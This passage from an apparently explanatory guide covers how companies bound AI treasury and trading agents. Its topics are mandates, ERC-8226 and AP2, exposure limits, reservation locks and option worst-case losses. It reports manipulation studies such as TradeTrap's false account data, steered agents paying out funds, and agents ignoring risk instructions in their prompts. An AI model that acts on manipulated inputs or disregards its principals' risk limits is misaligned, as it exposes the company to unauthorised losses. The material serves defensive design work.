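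National Law Review suggests that banks could offer agents an official connection with permissions and limits for each agent, and should extend their new terms to the treasury management agreements that companies sign. The example company should therefore read its own agreement before it connects anything. If the bank offers a corporate payment interface and the agreement allows automated use, the agent can prepare the supplier payments and the policy engine can send them with its own credential. Otherwise, an employee has to log in and send them.

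## Writing the mandate and choosing eligible assets

A policy engine compares each proposal with the mandate, so somebody has to write the mandate in terms a program can check. The treasurer starts with one sentence, "keep our spare cash safe and pay suppliers". A new employee would ask what several of those words mean, but a language model is more likely to act on a plausible interpretation without asking.

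The hardest word is "safe". US Treasury bonds carry little risk of non-payment, but their market price falls when interest rates rise. As a rough rule,

percentage fall in price ≈ duration × rise in yields (in percentage points),

where duration, in years, measures how far off the bond's payments lie on average. If yields rise by one point, $600,000 in a fund of long Treasury bonds with a duration of 16 years loses about $96,000. The same sum in a Treasury-bill fund with a duration of 0.1 years loses about $600. Both funds hold only government debt, and an agent could defend either choice. The treasurer removes the ambiguity by naming the funds.

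The other words also need defining. "Spare" needs a minimum cash balance, "suppliers" needs a list, and "pay" needs some evidence that the company owes the money. The sentence also leaves out who can change the instructions and when they expire.

### The treasury account's mandate

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Principal | The company; the treasurer and the finance director sign together |
| Agent | One agent with its own credential; it may not pass its authority to another agent |
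| Accounts | Brokerage account ($800,000); linked bank account, for money in transit; stablecoin wallet ($200,000) |
| Permitted actions | Read balances and prices; buy eligible funds with available cash; sell funds the account holds; cancel its own orders; move cash between the brokerage and bank accounts; pay approved suppliers; redeem stablecoins with their issuer for dollars |
| Eligible assets | US dollars; a Treasury-bill fund, a short-term Treasury fund and a short-term corporate bond fund, each listed by official identifier; one stablecoin, listed by chain and contract address |
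| Counterparties | The broker, the bank, the stablecoin's issuer and suppliers on the approved list |
| Amounts | $60,000 per order; $20,000 per supplier payment; $50,000 a day and $400,000 over the term for all supplier payments together |
| Cash to keep | $100,000 must remain at the broker after any purchase |
| Evidence | Each payment must match an unpaid invoice in the company's ledger by supplier, number, currency and amount |
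| Time window | Orders from 9:30 to 16:00 New York time on trading days; payments from 9:00 to 17:00 on business days |
| Term | 2 November 2026 to 29 January 2027 |
| Revocation | Either signatory alone, with immediate effect |
| Asset that loses eligibility | Sell only, for ten business days; then the treasurer decides |
| Anything not listed | Refuse |

The order cap allows the 500-share order that the treasurer wanted in the earlier example, which costs $50,025, and blocks the mistaken order for 5,000. The total for the whole term matters because, with only a daily cap of $50,000, a steered agent could pay out $1,000,000 in twenty business days.

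The ban on passing authority to other agents keeps the chain of responsibility short. Gong (2026) points out in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that an agent may already depend on an outside model, a data provider and a wallet operator. In that case, checking the login at the start is not enough, because each step that moves money has to stay inside the principal's mandate.

The last row sets what happens when the mandate doesn't cover a case. If an invoice arrives in euros, the engine refuses it, because nobody has authorised a currency exchange. This will sometimes block a sensible action, so the refusal should name the field that failed so staff can decide whether to change it. Blank fields should also block actions. For example, if somebody forgets to fill in the largest payment, the engine should treat the limit as zero, not as unlimited.

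One signatory can be allowed to narrow the mandate alone, while widening it requires both. Some changes, such as adding a payee, can widen the mandate without changing any stated amount. Dakota, a payments company, lets customers set a rule that gives each payee a separate budget. If the rule allows $20,000 per supplier per day with no overall limit, adding a sixth supplier raises the maximum daily outflow from $100,000 to $120,000. Dakota therefore accepts a new payee only if the rule caps the total amount or number of payments, but customers can remove payees at any time.

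### Identifying an asset and its units

Anyone can create a token with the name and symbol of a well-known stablecoin. The mandate therefore identifies a token by its blockchain and its contract address, the location of the program that records who owns it. Both are necessary because the same address on another chain can belong to an unrelated contract. The engine should compare the entire address because fraudsters generate addresses that match the first and last few characters of the real one. Some issuers can also replace the code behind a fixed address, so somebody has to watch for upgrades.

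The names and tickers of securities cause similar problems. In March 2020 the SEC suspended trading in Zoom Technologies, whose ticker was ZOOM, partly because investors had confused it with the video company Zoom, whose ticker is ZM. An International Securities Identification Number (ISIN) is safer than a name or ticker. The last of its twelve characters is a check digit that catches most typing errors, but not the choice of the wrong fund. One ISIN can trade on several exchanges and in several currencies, so the order also needs a venue and a currency. After a share consolidation, a US security usually gets a new identifier. The engine will then block purchases until a person has reviewed the change.

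"Buy 5,000" could mean 5,000 shares, which cost about $500,000 at $100 each, or $5,000 worth, which is 50 shares. Every amount therefore needs a unit. Tokens add the matter of decimals, because a blockchain stores whole numbers of a token's smallest unit. For a token with six decimals, a cap of 20,000 tokens is

20,000 × 10⁶ = 20,000,000,000 base units.

If a token has six decimals but a developer assumes eighteen, a cap meant to be 20,000 tokens becomes 2 × 10²² base units, or 20 quadrillion tokens, and no payment will reach it. Assuming too few decimals blocks almost every payment, so staff notice that mistake on the first day. A test payment just above the intended cap catches the dangerous mistake of assuming too many.

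### Buying, shorting, borrowing and writing options

The mandate needs a separate permission for each thing the agent may do with an eligible asset. If the agent buys a fund with available cash, the company can lose at most the purchase price. If it borrows from the broker to buy more, the loss can exceed what the company had in the account. Short selling (selling borrowed shares) and writing uncovered call options have no maximum loss.

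A plain permission to "sell" can accidentally allow short sales. Suppose the account holds 1,000 shares and the agent sends two orders to sell 600 each. The engine approves each order because it is smaller than the holding, but together they leave the account short by 200 shares if the broker allows it. A rise in the share price from $100 to $130 would then cost the account $6,000. The engine has to subtract open sell orders from the holding before it approves another, and the treasurer should ask the broker to disable short selling, borrowing and options. For the wallet, the mandate's list of actions leaves out token allowances.

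### When a held asset loses its eligibility

A fund may change its investment policy, or a stablecoin's issuer may run into trouble, after the agent has bought the asset. Deleting its entry from the list would be a mistake, because the engine blocks everything that is not listed and the company would be unable to sell an asset it no longer wants.

The mandate uses a sell-only status instead. The engine blocks new purchases, cancels open buy orders and turns off automatic reinvestment of dividends, while sales continue under the usual limits. For the stablecoin, selling means redeeming it with the issuer, so the mandate permits redemption from the start.

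The deadline prevents sell-only from becoming permanent. Ten business days suits a fund whose strategy has drifted, because a forced sale on the first morning could get a poor price. That's far too long for a stablecoin that may be failing, so the treasurer can shorten it to hours. If an exchange still has trading halted at the deadline, the agent can't sell, so it should report the holding and leave the decision to the treasurer.

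### ERC-8226, a draft mandate for regulated tokens

Ethereum developers propose common interfaces in documents called ERCs (Ethereum Requests for Comments). *ERC-8226* (Rossi, Lo Buglio and colleagues, April 2026), a draft from the tokenisation company Brickken, proposes an interface for AI agents that handle regulated tokens, such as units in a fund that only investors with a verified identity may hold.

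The principal grants the mandate, either directly or by signing a message that somebody else submits. The principal also names a compliance provider, an outside contract that confirms the principal's identity and eligibility. Without that confirmation, the registry of mandates rejects the grant. Each mandate covers one agent, one principal and one token. It contains a start and end time, a list of actions, a maximum per transaction and a maximum over its lifetime. To set no limit, the principal must enter the largest number the field can hold. The signature covers the chain, the registry's address and a counter, which stops anyone from reusing an old grant after the principal revokes it.

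Suppose the company puts some cash into a tokenised fund and allows the agent 20,000 units per transaction and 50,000 in total. When the agent tries to move units, the token's contract queries the registry within the same transaction, and the registry checks in order that:

1. a mandate exists;
2. nobody has frozen the agent or the principal;
3. the time lies within the term;
4. the principal has not revoked the mandate;
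5. the mandate lists the action;
6. the amount fits the transaction cap;
7. the amount fits what remains of the total.

If a transfer fails any check, the registry returns the first failed check as the reason. Under a mandate with a total of 50,000 units, two transfers of 20,000 pass and a third fails because only 10,000 units remain. Extending the mandate's term doesn't restore the units already used, so enforcing the treasury's $50,000 daily limit would require a new mandate every day or a separate program that tracks each day's total.

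The draft has no field for the recipient or the price. A transfer of 20,000 units to a thief therefore passes the same checks as one to a supplier, unless the token's own rules exclude the thief. Each mandate has its own cap, so a principal who grants five mandates has no overall cap. Caps are set in tokens instead of dollars, which avoids relying on an outside price feed but lets the cap's dollar value change with the token's price. If a unit rises from $1.00 to $1.30, the 20,000-unit cap allows transfers worth $26,000.

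The registry consults the compliance provider when the principal grants or extends a mandate, not at each transfer. Rossi and colleagues chose this so that a provider's outage would not halt every token that refers to it. If the principal loses eligibility during the term, the registry therefore does not detect it, and either the token's own check or a freeze has to stop the agent. Rossi and colleagues recommend short mandates for tokens that have no check of their own.

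Most existing tokens, probably including the treasury's stablecoin, can't have the mandate check added to their code. The company would instead have to keep the wallet's signing key away from the agent and route transfers through an executor, a contract that checks each transfer against the mandate before forwarding it.

In the discussion thread for the draft by Rossi and colleagues, developers who built a test token reported a problem with revoking mandates. Some tokens check only agents that have a mandate and apply the ordinary allowance rules to everybody else. If revoking a mandate deleted its record, an agent with an old allowance could still use it, without the mandate's limits. The draft now requires registries to keep the record and mark it as revoked.

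### AP2, a payment mandate

In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) for agents that shop. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for passkeys, announced on 28 April 2026 that Google had contributed the protocol to it, according to PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance*.

The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, divides the agent's authority between two mandates. A Checkout Mandate shows the merchant what the agent may buy, and a Payment Mandate shows the payment companies what it may spend. If the user will be absent, both start as "open" mandates, which contain constraints, the agent's public key and preferably a short expiry. The user approves them on a screen that no language model controls. When the agent finds a purchase, it signs "closed" mandates for that exact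 basket and price. The merchant and the payment companies then use deterministic code to check the closed mandates against the open ones.

The constraints can specify which combinations of items the agent may buy. In an example from AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the user wants one pair of shoes, red or blue, and one pair of socks. An order for red shoes and socks passes, while an order for red shoes and blue shoes fails, although both contain two items. AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists constraints on the payee, the payment instrument, the amount, the date and the total budget for repeated payments. If a merchant cannot resolve a constraint, it can return an error that brings the user back to approve the purchase personally.

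| | ERC-8226 | AP2 v0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Moving regulated tokens | Buying from merchants |
| Granted by | A principal whom a compliance provider has cleared | The user, or an agent provider on a trusted list |
| Recipient | No field | Permitted merchants and payees |
| Amount | Per transaction and lifetime total, in token units | Range per payment, and a budget for repeated ones |
| Checked by | The token's contract or an executor | Merchant and payment companies |
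| Ends through | Expiry, revocation or a freeze | Expiry; the core specification has no revocation step |

AP2 has the recipient field that ERC-8226 lacks, but it requires the merchant to sign a machine-readable checkout. An ordinary supplier's invoice doesn't meet that requirement, and AP2 doesn't cover fund trades. The treasury can borrow ideas from both formats, but its policy engine needs its own mandate.

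AP2 has two weaknesses that matter to anyone copying it. The specification forbids using one open mandate for several purchases at once, but it relies on the shopping agent to follow this rule while elsewhere treating that agent as a potential attacker. Merchants and payment companies would be wise to keep their own record of used mandates. The *Agent Governance Protocol* from BIAN, a banking standards body promoting an alternative, also objects that AP2 has no way to revoke an agent's authority while it runs and keeps no record of the policy behind a payment. BIAN's criticism uses names from before AP2 version 0.2, and the signed open mandates now preserve the user's constraints, which partly answers the objection about records. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found no widely adopted reference implementation of AP2 in early 2026.

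The specification also leaves open how the agent turns the user's wishes into constraints. A language model drafts the constraints, so a user who approves the draft without reading it signs the model's interpretation of those wishes.

### Rules and purpose

People wrote every field of the treasury's mandate, but a trade can still satisfy all of them and defeat their aim. Suppose the brokerage account holds $460,000 in cash, and a tax bill of $350,000 is due on Friday. The treasurer has mentioned the bill in an email but has not entered it in the ledger. From Tuesday to Thursday, the agent places two $60,000 orders a day for eligible funds. Each order is within the cap, and the sixth leaves the $100,000 in cash that the mandate requires. On Friday the company is $250,000 short. Cash from selling the funds that day would not arrive until Monday, and the $200,000 in stablecoins would not cover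 the shortfall even if the issuer redeemed them at once.

A tighter mandate solves much of this. The treasurer changes the "cash to keep" field from $100,000 to $100,000 plus everything due in the next ten business days. With the tax bill in the ledger, the figure becomes $450,000 and the agent can invest only $10,000. Any aim that someone can express in numbers and the engine can check against reliable records belongs in the mandate. However, the new rule doesn't account for bills that nobody has entered in the ledger.

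Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of blockchain payments between agents, criticise authorisation in general for filtering single transactions, which a series of valid payments can defeat through repetition, splitting or timing. They add that a permission granted in advance may no longer match what the owner would agree to. Better drafting can partly solve the first problem, since their survey includes policies with cumulative limits, and the treasury's daily total stops an agent from splitting one large payment into many. The second is harder to solve, because the expiry date makes the owners reconsider only every three months, and the tax bill caused trouble within a week.

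A language model could be used to judge whether an action serves its purpose. A participant in the ERC-8226 discussion pointed out that a transfer can respect every cap and still go to the wrong party, or be one that a fraudster has talked the principal into. Rossi and colleagues replied that contextual judgement is "out of scope by design", because token issuers could not implement or certify such a subjective policy consistently. They would accept a separate reviewer alongside the mandate, as long as it could not change the result of the mandate check.

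The same participant tried this with a cap of 100 tokens on two transfers that the test token's developers had made on a test network. The mandate check allowed a transfer of 90 tokens and blocked one of 101. A separate review approved the first with some concerns and rejected the second. Because the review matched the mandate check both times, the trial doesn't show whether the reviewer would object when it should to a transfer that the rules allow.

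A model's judgement can still be useful, although certification is a good reason to keep it out of the mandate check. A model that had read the treasurer's email could have held back the purchases. It could also be wrong, or be misled by a forged email about a bill that doesn't exist. Holding back $360,000 for a week costs about $276 in lost interest at 4% a year, which is cheap compared with a missed tax payment. The treasurer can therefore let a model delay purchases that look suspicious, but not approve purchases that the check has refused. Delays are harder to justify for supplier payments, because a forged complaint about a supplier could hold up a payment that the company owes. Each hold therefore needs a time limit and a person who will review it.

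## Setting exposure limits

Exposure is the amount an account could lose or owe through its positions and open orders. The treasury's mandate caps each order at $60,000 and requires $100,000 to stay in cash, but the agent could still put the other $700,000 in the brokerage account into a single corporate bond fund through twelve orders. The treasurer needs several caps to limit exposure, because even a small, well-priced order can raise it too far.

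### The limits and their formulas

In the table, *n* is the number of shares in a new purchase and *r* is a reference price, such as the current market price. *P* is the market value of a position, negative if the position is short, and *B* is the value of open buy orders for the same asset. *E* is the value of the account minus its debts.

| Limit | What the engine compares with the cap | Failure it stops |
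|---|---|---|
| Order size | *n* × *r*, and also *n* | Wrong amount or unit |
| Price collar | Distance between the order's price and *r*, divided by *r* | Order far from the market |
| Position size | *P* + *B* + *n* × *r* | Many acceptable orders for one asset |
| Concentration | (*P* + *B* + *n* × *r*) / *E*, per asset, issuer or sector | One bad holding sinks the account |
| Gross exposure | Sum of all positions, ignoring minus signs | Large bets that seem to offset each other |
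| Net exposure | Sum of all positions, with minus signs | A market-wide move against the account |
| Leverage | Gross exposure / *E* | Losing more than the account holds |
| Worst-case loss | Largest loss at any possible price | Obligations much larger than the order's price |
| Order rate | New orders in a minute, hour or day | Runaway repetition |
| Daily loss | *E* this morning + deposits − withdrawals − *E* now | Many small losses |

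The order-size limit needs both a dollar value and a share count. If a faulty feed prices a $100 fund at $5, an order for 5,000 shares seems to cost $25,000 and passes the value cap, but a cap of 600 shares stops it. FIA's *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), guidance from the futures industry's trade association that covers AI as well as older systems, recommends repeating the size check whenever somebody changes an order. It also recommends refusing orders for any instrument without a size limit.

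A 1% collar on a fund priced at $100 means the agent can't bid more than $101. A market order has no set price, so the engine should convert it into a limit order at the edge of the collar. The collar fails if the reference price is wrong, so FIA suggests checking how old each incoming price is and comparing it with the previous price, the gap between bids and offers, and a recent average. It also suggests blocking orders while somebody investigates an odd value.

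Net exposure can understate risk. An account with $300,000 of shares and $280,000 of short sales has a net exposure of $20,000, but its gross exposure is $580,000. If the shares it holds fall by 10% and those it sold short rise by 10%, it loses $58,000. The treasury agent can't sell short, so its gross and net exposure are equal.

When calculating the daily loss, the engine has to include falls in the price of funds the account still holds and exclude money the company moved. If the brokerage account drops from $800,000 to $750,000 on a day when $40,000 went to the bank, the loss is $10,000. Because the count restarts every morning, an agent that loses 2.9% a day never reaches a 3% limit, even though it has lost 13.7% after five days. A second limit, on the fall from the account's highest value, covers losses that build up over several days.

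A cap on the order rate should never block cancellations, because an agent in trouble may need to send many of them. FIA also recommends a throttle on repeated executions, like the one in RTS 6, but lets the trader set the limit because the right limit depends on the strategy.

All of these limits should be hard blocks, which the sender of an order cannot override. Soft warnings, which the sender can dismiss, did not stop a Citigroup trader's mistaken order in 2022.

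### Whose figures the engine should use

Code outside the model has to compute every limit in the table. The agent can run the same calculations to avoid proposing orders that will fail, but, as with payments, the engine should ignore the agent's results. Wang and Saxena cite an attack study, TradeTrap, in which false reports about an agent's account turned a 0.91% gain into a 61.02% loss. The agent's position utilisation, or how much of its capital it had committed, rose from about 21% to 647%.

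The engine should take positions, cash and acknowledged orders from the broker, and prices from a feed that the agent cannot choose or edit. The broker's records don't yet include an order that the engine has just sent, so the engine also needs its own ledger. Professional traders compare their records with a "drop copy", a separate report of their trades that the exchange sends almost immediately. A company without a drop copy can compare the engine's ledger with the broker's order list every minute and block purchases while the two differ.

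The broker's position limits are a useful backup but cannot replace the company's. FIA's *Order Handling for Executing Brokers* (2019) describes them as "speed bumps" for clients who trade through several systems, because the broker's check may not include all of a client's trades. Moreover, the thresholds that brokers set under Rule 15c3-5 protect the broker.

### Why open orders count

The corporate bond fund trades less than the two Treasury funds, so the treasurer gives it tighter limits of $50,000 per order and $200,000 for the whole position. The account holds $160,000 of the fund, and the agent has $30,000 of buy orders waiting at the exchange. It now proposes to buy another $25,000.

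| Check | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Order size, cap $50,000 | $25,000 | Pass |
| Position, ignoring open orders, cap $200,000 | $160,000 + $25,000 = $185,000 | Pass |
| Position, with open orders, cap $200,000 | $160,000 + $30,000 + $25,000 = $215,000 | Refuse |

If the engine ignored the open orders and they all filled, the position would exceed its limit by $15,000 even though every order had passed its checks, and it would be too late to cancel them. Article 15 of RTS 6, whose UK text appears in *Resilience of Trading Systems*, therefore requires investment firms to count every order toward their limits as soon as they send it. FIA recommends the same for position limits.

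The engine shouldn't subtract open sell orders from open buys, because the buys may fill while the sells do not. It should value an open purchase at the highest price the agent has agreed to pay. If the agent asks to cancel an order, the order still counts until the broker confirms the cancellation, since it may fill in the meantime.

When open orders count toward an exposure limit, orders that never fill still use up part of it. Feng and colleagues report that in the trial of Steward, the investing system with a fixed core, 180 of 492 orders expired or were cancelled without filling. An expiry time on each order frees that part of the limit sooner.

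### Two agents checked at the same moment

Suppose the $30,000 of orders has expired, so the fund can buy $40,000 more before it reaches its $200,000 limit. Suppose also that the company has added a second agent, and both agents propose to buy $25,000 at the same moment. Each check adds $25,000 to the current $160,000 and gets $185,000, so both orders pass and the position reaches $210,000. A single agent that makes two tool calls at once can cause the same problem.

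*Global Coherence* (2026), a paper on teams of agents, proves that agents cannot protect a shared budget if each checks only its own spending, because no agent can see the others' shares. Stricter checks by each agent therefore wouldn't help. *Token Budgets* (2026) reports an experiment that used spending on model calls instead of trades. Three agents each checked the same budget before any of them had spent from it, and together they spent 69 units against a cap of 60. They went over the cap in all 30 runs, even though the code looked correct. When the programmers added a lock and reserved the money before each call, none of 30 runs went over.

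For the treasury's orders, a reservation would work like this:

1. The engine locks the fund's record, so that it handles one proposal at a time.
2. It adds up the position, the open orders, earlier reservations and the highest possible cost of the new order.
3. If the total fits, it saves a reservation under a unique order number and releases the lock. Only then does it send the order.
4. A fill turns the reservation into part of the position, while a rejection or confirmed cancellation frees it.
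5. If the connection fails and nobody knows whether the broker received the order, the reservation stays until the broker's records settle the question.

The first agent's order now reserves $25,000. The check on the second agent's order comes to $210,000, so the engine rejects that order. The engine uses the order number to avoid counting the same purchase twice once the broker lists it as open.

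*Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, also distinguishes a preliminary check, which reserves nothing, from a reservation that survives a crash. When the outcome is unclear and no better measurement exists, it counts the full reserved amount as used. This is the safer assumption for a trading agent, because if the engine freed the $25,000 after a timeout and sent the order again, the company might buy twice.

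Instead of sharing one ledger, the company could give each agent a fixed share of the $40,000. With $20,000 each, the two agents cannot exceed the total even if they never communicate, but neither can place a $25,000 order, even if the other's share is unused. *Token Budgets* also tested a split like this, giving each of three agents 20 units. The program refused all three because it estimated that each might need 31 units, and it admitted them once each had 33.

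Budgets that agents divide among themselves also need a check that rejects negative amounts. In *Concordat* (2026), a framework for agents that hand work to one another, the receiving agent's allowance comes out of the sender's. An early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent that handed over minus $10,000 would have raised its own allowance by $10,000. The next version fixed this.

### Leverage and volatile markets

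An account that borrows to hold assets worth five times its own money loses everything if their prices fall by 20%. A drop that large is more likely when the market is volatile, so a sensible leverage limit falls as volatility rises. Agents do not necessarily reduce their leverage themselves when this happens.

Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, studied 6,400 closed positions that AI agents had held in crypto perpetual futures, contracts with no expiry date that traders usually buy with borrowed money. Customers configured the agents on a platform that the researchers' own laboratory built. The researchers sorted the positions into six groups by how much prices had moved over the previous 24 hours. Volatility was 5.7 times as high in the most volatile group as in the least volatile, but median leverage was 5x in every group.

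A platform liquidates a position, closing it by force, when the money behind it has nearly run out. This happened to 0.7% of positions in the calmest group and 4.3% in the wildest. The 205 liquidations were 3.2% of all positions but made up 74% of gross losses. About 62% of the liquidations came from agents with a momentum strategy and the highest setting for trading frequency, which held about 11% of positions.

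The laboratory had tried to fix the problem with a prompt that required agents to state how far the price was from liquidation before they opened a position. The agents did so in 45% of cases and chose the same position sizes anyway. Positions with a stated distance were liquidated 5.8% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the others, probably because agents stated the distance when they were already planning an aggressive trade. Most of the accounts used simulated money, and the simulation liquidated positions later than the real exchange would have, so these figures shouldn't be taken as forecasts. But they support Barton and colleagues' conclusion that the limit should be enforced in the code that sends the order.

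The study also suggests that customers should test whether a setting actually limits the agent. On this platform, agents traded far more often than the frequency setting indicated when the customer's written strategy called for more trading. On the laboratory's earlier platform, the setting overrode the written strategy.

### Option losses

A put is an option to sell shares at a fixed price, the strike. One contract usually covers 100 shares. In an example from Wang and Saxena, an agent sells a put with a strike of $100, buys another with a strike of $95 and receives $1.00 per share on balance. If *S* is the share price when both options expire,

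loss per contract = 100 × [max(100 − *S*, 0) − max(95 − *S*, 0) − 1.00].

| Share price at expiry | Both puts | Without the bought put |
|---|---|---|
| $105 | $100 gain | $100 gain |
| $97 | $200 loss | $200 loss |
| $95 | $400 loss | $400 loss |
| $80 | $400 loss | $1,900 loss |
| $0 | $400 loss | $9,900 loss |

Below $95, the bought put gains as much as the sold one loses, so the loss stays at $400. The last column keeps the $1.00 credit for comparison, but an agent that skipped the bought put would save its price, so its maximum loss would be slightly below $9,900.

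Limits on order size don't reflect this difference. Ten contracts bring in $1,000 with or without the protection, so both orders are far below a $50,000 cap on order value, and both count the same toward a cap on the number of contracts. However, the worst-case loss is $4,000 with the protection and $99,000 without it.

The engine can calculate the exact worst-case loss if all the options are on the same share and expire on the same day. Profit or loss at expiry changes linearly with the share price between neighbouring strikes, so the engine only has to compute the loss at a share price of zero and at each strike, then check whether the loss keeps growing above the highest strike. It should take the strikes and quantities from the order itself, because an attacker could falsify a "maximum loss" figure supplied by one of the agent's tools.

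The check above the highest strike matters for call options, which oblige their seller to deliver shares at the strike price. An agent that sells a call with a strike of $100 for $1.00 per share, without holding the shares or another call, loses $4,900 per contract if the price reaches $150 and $19,900 if it reaches $300. Since the share price has no ceiling, any maximum loss would be a guess about how far the price might rise. The engine should refuse the order, without calculating a maximum loss, if the agent would have sold more calls than its bought calls and shares can cover.

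The worst case for the whole order assumes that every part of it fills. If the agent sends the two puts separately, the exchange may fill only the sold one, and the account then risks about $9,900 instead of $400. The account is exposed in the same way if the agent later sells the $95 put, though that sale looks small and harmless. The engine must therefore calculate the worst-case loss on the position that would exist after each order.

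Wang and Saxena recommend that brokers calculate the maximum loss for the whole order and for each part alone, and refuse the order if any of these losses is unlimited or exceeds the account's cap. Brokers who applied this literally would refuse even a fully protected pair of calls, because the sold call alone has no maximum loss. The rule would work if brokers required the agent to send both parts as one order that cannot fill in pieces, and used the separate figures only when a part could fill or close alone. One of the open-source projects they scored, alpaca-options-agent, already sends each trade as a single order. Only four of the 22 systems that could place orders calculated and enforced a maximum loss.

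A position with a bounded loss can still require a lot of cash. Suppose an account has sold a $100 put and bought a $95 put on the same stock. The holder of the $100 put may exercise it early, and the account then has to pay $10,000 per contract for the shares before it can use its own put to sell them at $95. An agent that trades options therefore needs a cash limit as well as a loss limit.

### Limits in published agents

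Published designs show which limits developers combine, but the developers chose the numbers for particular strategies. Steward's blocking rules would set the following limits in the $800,000 brokerage account.

| Steward's limit | Share of the account | On $800,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One position | 20% | $160,000 |
| One sector | 40% | $320,000 |
| Net exposure | 90% | $720,000 |
| Daily loss, after which it stops buying | 3% | $24,000 |

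Steward also skips any purchase priced more than 5% above or below the market price. It chooses among 80 shares and 21 funds, so a 20% cap forces it to spread its money. The treasury's mandate lists only three funds, so the same cap would leave at least $320,000 in cash, however safe the funds were.

In a simulation covering 2015–2026, Feng and colleagues applied Steward's rules to purchases of shares that had recently risen. The rules reduced the largest fall in value from 61% to 33% and the yearly return from 61% to 41%. When they removed only the rule that sells everything after a 3% daily loss, the largest fall was 60%, almost the same as with no rules. The position and sector caps therefore gave little protection against the largest fall in this test. The shares came from a list drawn up in 2026, which inflates all the returns, so only the differences between versions are informative.

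Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forecasting*, present Raven-Agent, which trades on prediction markets, where a contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. Code outside the model checks each order against five hard constraints:

- a cap on each trade;
- a cap on the total value of open positions;
- a cap on all contracts that depend on the same event;
- a stop that closes a position once it has lost a fixed fraction of its cost;
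- a ban on new positions once the account has fallen too far from its highest value, measured as (*W*max − *W*) / *W*max, where *W* is its current value.

The caps matter because Raven-Agent sizes its bets from the model's own estimate. For a contract that costs *q* and that the model expects to pay out with probability *p*, the stake is

stake = ¼ × (*p* − *q*) / (1 − *q*) × *W*,

or zero if *p* is below *q*. This is a quarter of the Kelly bet, the stake that maximises long-run growth when the probability is known. With $1,000, a price of $0.40 and an estimate of 55%, the agent stakes $62.50. If the model is wrongly convinced that the probability is 95%, the stake rises to about $229. The formula bets most when the model is most confident, so the limits on it must not depend on that confidence.

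In a replay of 42 trades on archived forecasts, Raven-Agent earned $131 on stakes of $820, while simpler rules lost money. The sample is small, and because the replay applied the constraints together, it doesn't show how much each one contributed.

Wang and colleagues also describe an experiment called Prediction Arena, in which six language models each traded $10,000 for 57 days. The models often ignored the risk advice in their prompts, but code kept them within a cap of 15% per market. All six still lost between 16% and 31%. A cap on each position limits the damage from one bad bet, but an agent that keeps making bad bets also needs a limit on its total loss.

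### Choosing a number

The treasurer can work backwards from the loss the company would accept. If *L* is that loss, *m* the fall in price before somebody notices the problem and sells, and *c* the cost of selling quickly,

position cap = *L* / (*m* + *c*).

Suppose the company would accept losing $8,000, or 1% of the brokerage account, on the corporate bond fund. Staff look at the account once a day. The treasurer assumes that in a bad market the fund could fall by 3% before staff act and that a quick sale would cost another 1%. The cap is $8,000 / 0.04 = $200,000, the limit in the earlier example.

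Faster detection allows a larger position for the same risk because the price has less time to fall. If staff looked only once a week, the 3% fall would become about 6.7% over five trading days, under the common assumption that price moves grow with the square root of time, and the cap would drop to roughly $104,000. That assumption understates the risk in a crisis, when one bad day often follows another.

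The limit on a single order depends on the fund's liquidity. If about $2 million of the fund changes hands on an average day and the treasurer wants no order to exceed 2.5% of that, the limit is $50,000. Trading volume can shrink just when the company wants to sell, and *Resilience of Trading Systems* requires investment firms to adjust their limits as prices and liquidity change.

The order rate limit should depend on how much a malfunction can cost before the next review. An agent that buys 500 shares and resells them across a ten-cent spread loses $50 each time. If staff review trades daily and the company would accept losing $500 this way between reviews, it can allow ten round trips, or 20 orders, a day.

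### Caps on assets that fall together

Separate caps can add up to one large bet. Suppose the mandate allowed a second corporate bond fund with its own $200,000 cap. If each position typically gains or loses $4,000 in a month, the typical change for both together is

√(4,000² + 4,000² + 2 × ρ × 4,000 × 4,000),

where the correlation ρ is 0 if the funds move independently and 1 if they move in step. The result is about $5,660 at zero and $8,000 at one. Two funds that hold similar bonds will be close to the second figure, so they should share a single cap. Raven-Agent's limit per event and Steward's limit per sector serve the same purpose.

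Holdings can share a risk that is less obvious than a common sector. If the stablecoin's issuer keeps its reserves at the company's own bank, trouble at that bank threatens both the cash and the tokens. Past correlations are also a weak guide, because assets that usually move separately often fall together when investors rush to sell.

Agents can create correlation by behaving alike. On the earlier of the two platforms that Barton and colleagues studied, agents traded customers' real money in a market of 12 crypto tokens. On 1 March 2026, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought the same token within one hour. Over 21 days, the average overlap between two accounts' holdings (the tokens both held divided by the tokens either held) rose from 0.30 to 0.47. All the agents used the same model, and with only 12 tokens some overlap was inevitable. A company that runs several agents on one model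 should still add up their positions before it applies a limit, since the agents may make the same mistakes at the same time.

### What a tight cap costs

A cap close to the usual order size will block ordinary trades. The treasurer's 500-share order from the first example costs $50,025 at $100.05 a share, so a $50,000 cap would block it for being $25 too large. The agent could split the order, but then the cap only adds work. Setting the cap 10% or 20% above the largest routine order avoids most of these blocks and still stops an order ten times too large.

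Limits designed for purchases can also keep the company from selling a falling fund quickly. With a $50,000 cap per order, selling a $200,000 position takes at least four orders, and a strict limit on the order rate could spread them over hours. The engine can allow larger and more frequent orders when they only reduce a position the account already holds. The price collar should still apply, because a steered agent could otherwise sell everything far below the market price.

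Some trades that the limit blocks will be right for the company, so it needs a way to let them through. *Resilience of Trading Systems* allows an investment firm to submit a blocked order only in exceptional circumstances, for one trade, after risk staff verify it and a designated person authorises it. Approving a single trade this way is slower than raising the cap for everyone, but people often forget to lower a raised cap.

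The value of a tighter cap depends on how often it prevents a mistake and how much each mistake would cost. Suppose that halving the $60,000 order cap sends 100 more legitimate orders a year to a person, and that each review takes $10 of staff time, for a total of $1,000 a year. If reversing a mistaken purchase costs 1% of its value, the lower cap saves at most $300 per mistake, so the agent would have to make more than three such mistakes a year to justify it. A mistaken supplier payment may be unrecoverable, in which case halving the $20,000 payment cap would save $10,000 per mistake. At the same yearly review cost, that lower cap would pay for itself if it stopped one mistaken payment in ten years.

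## Gating withdrawals and transfers out of custody

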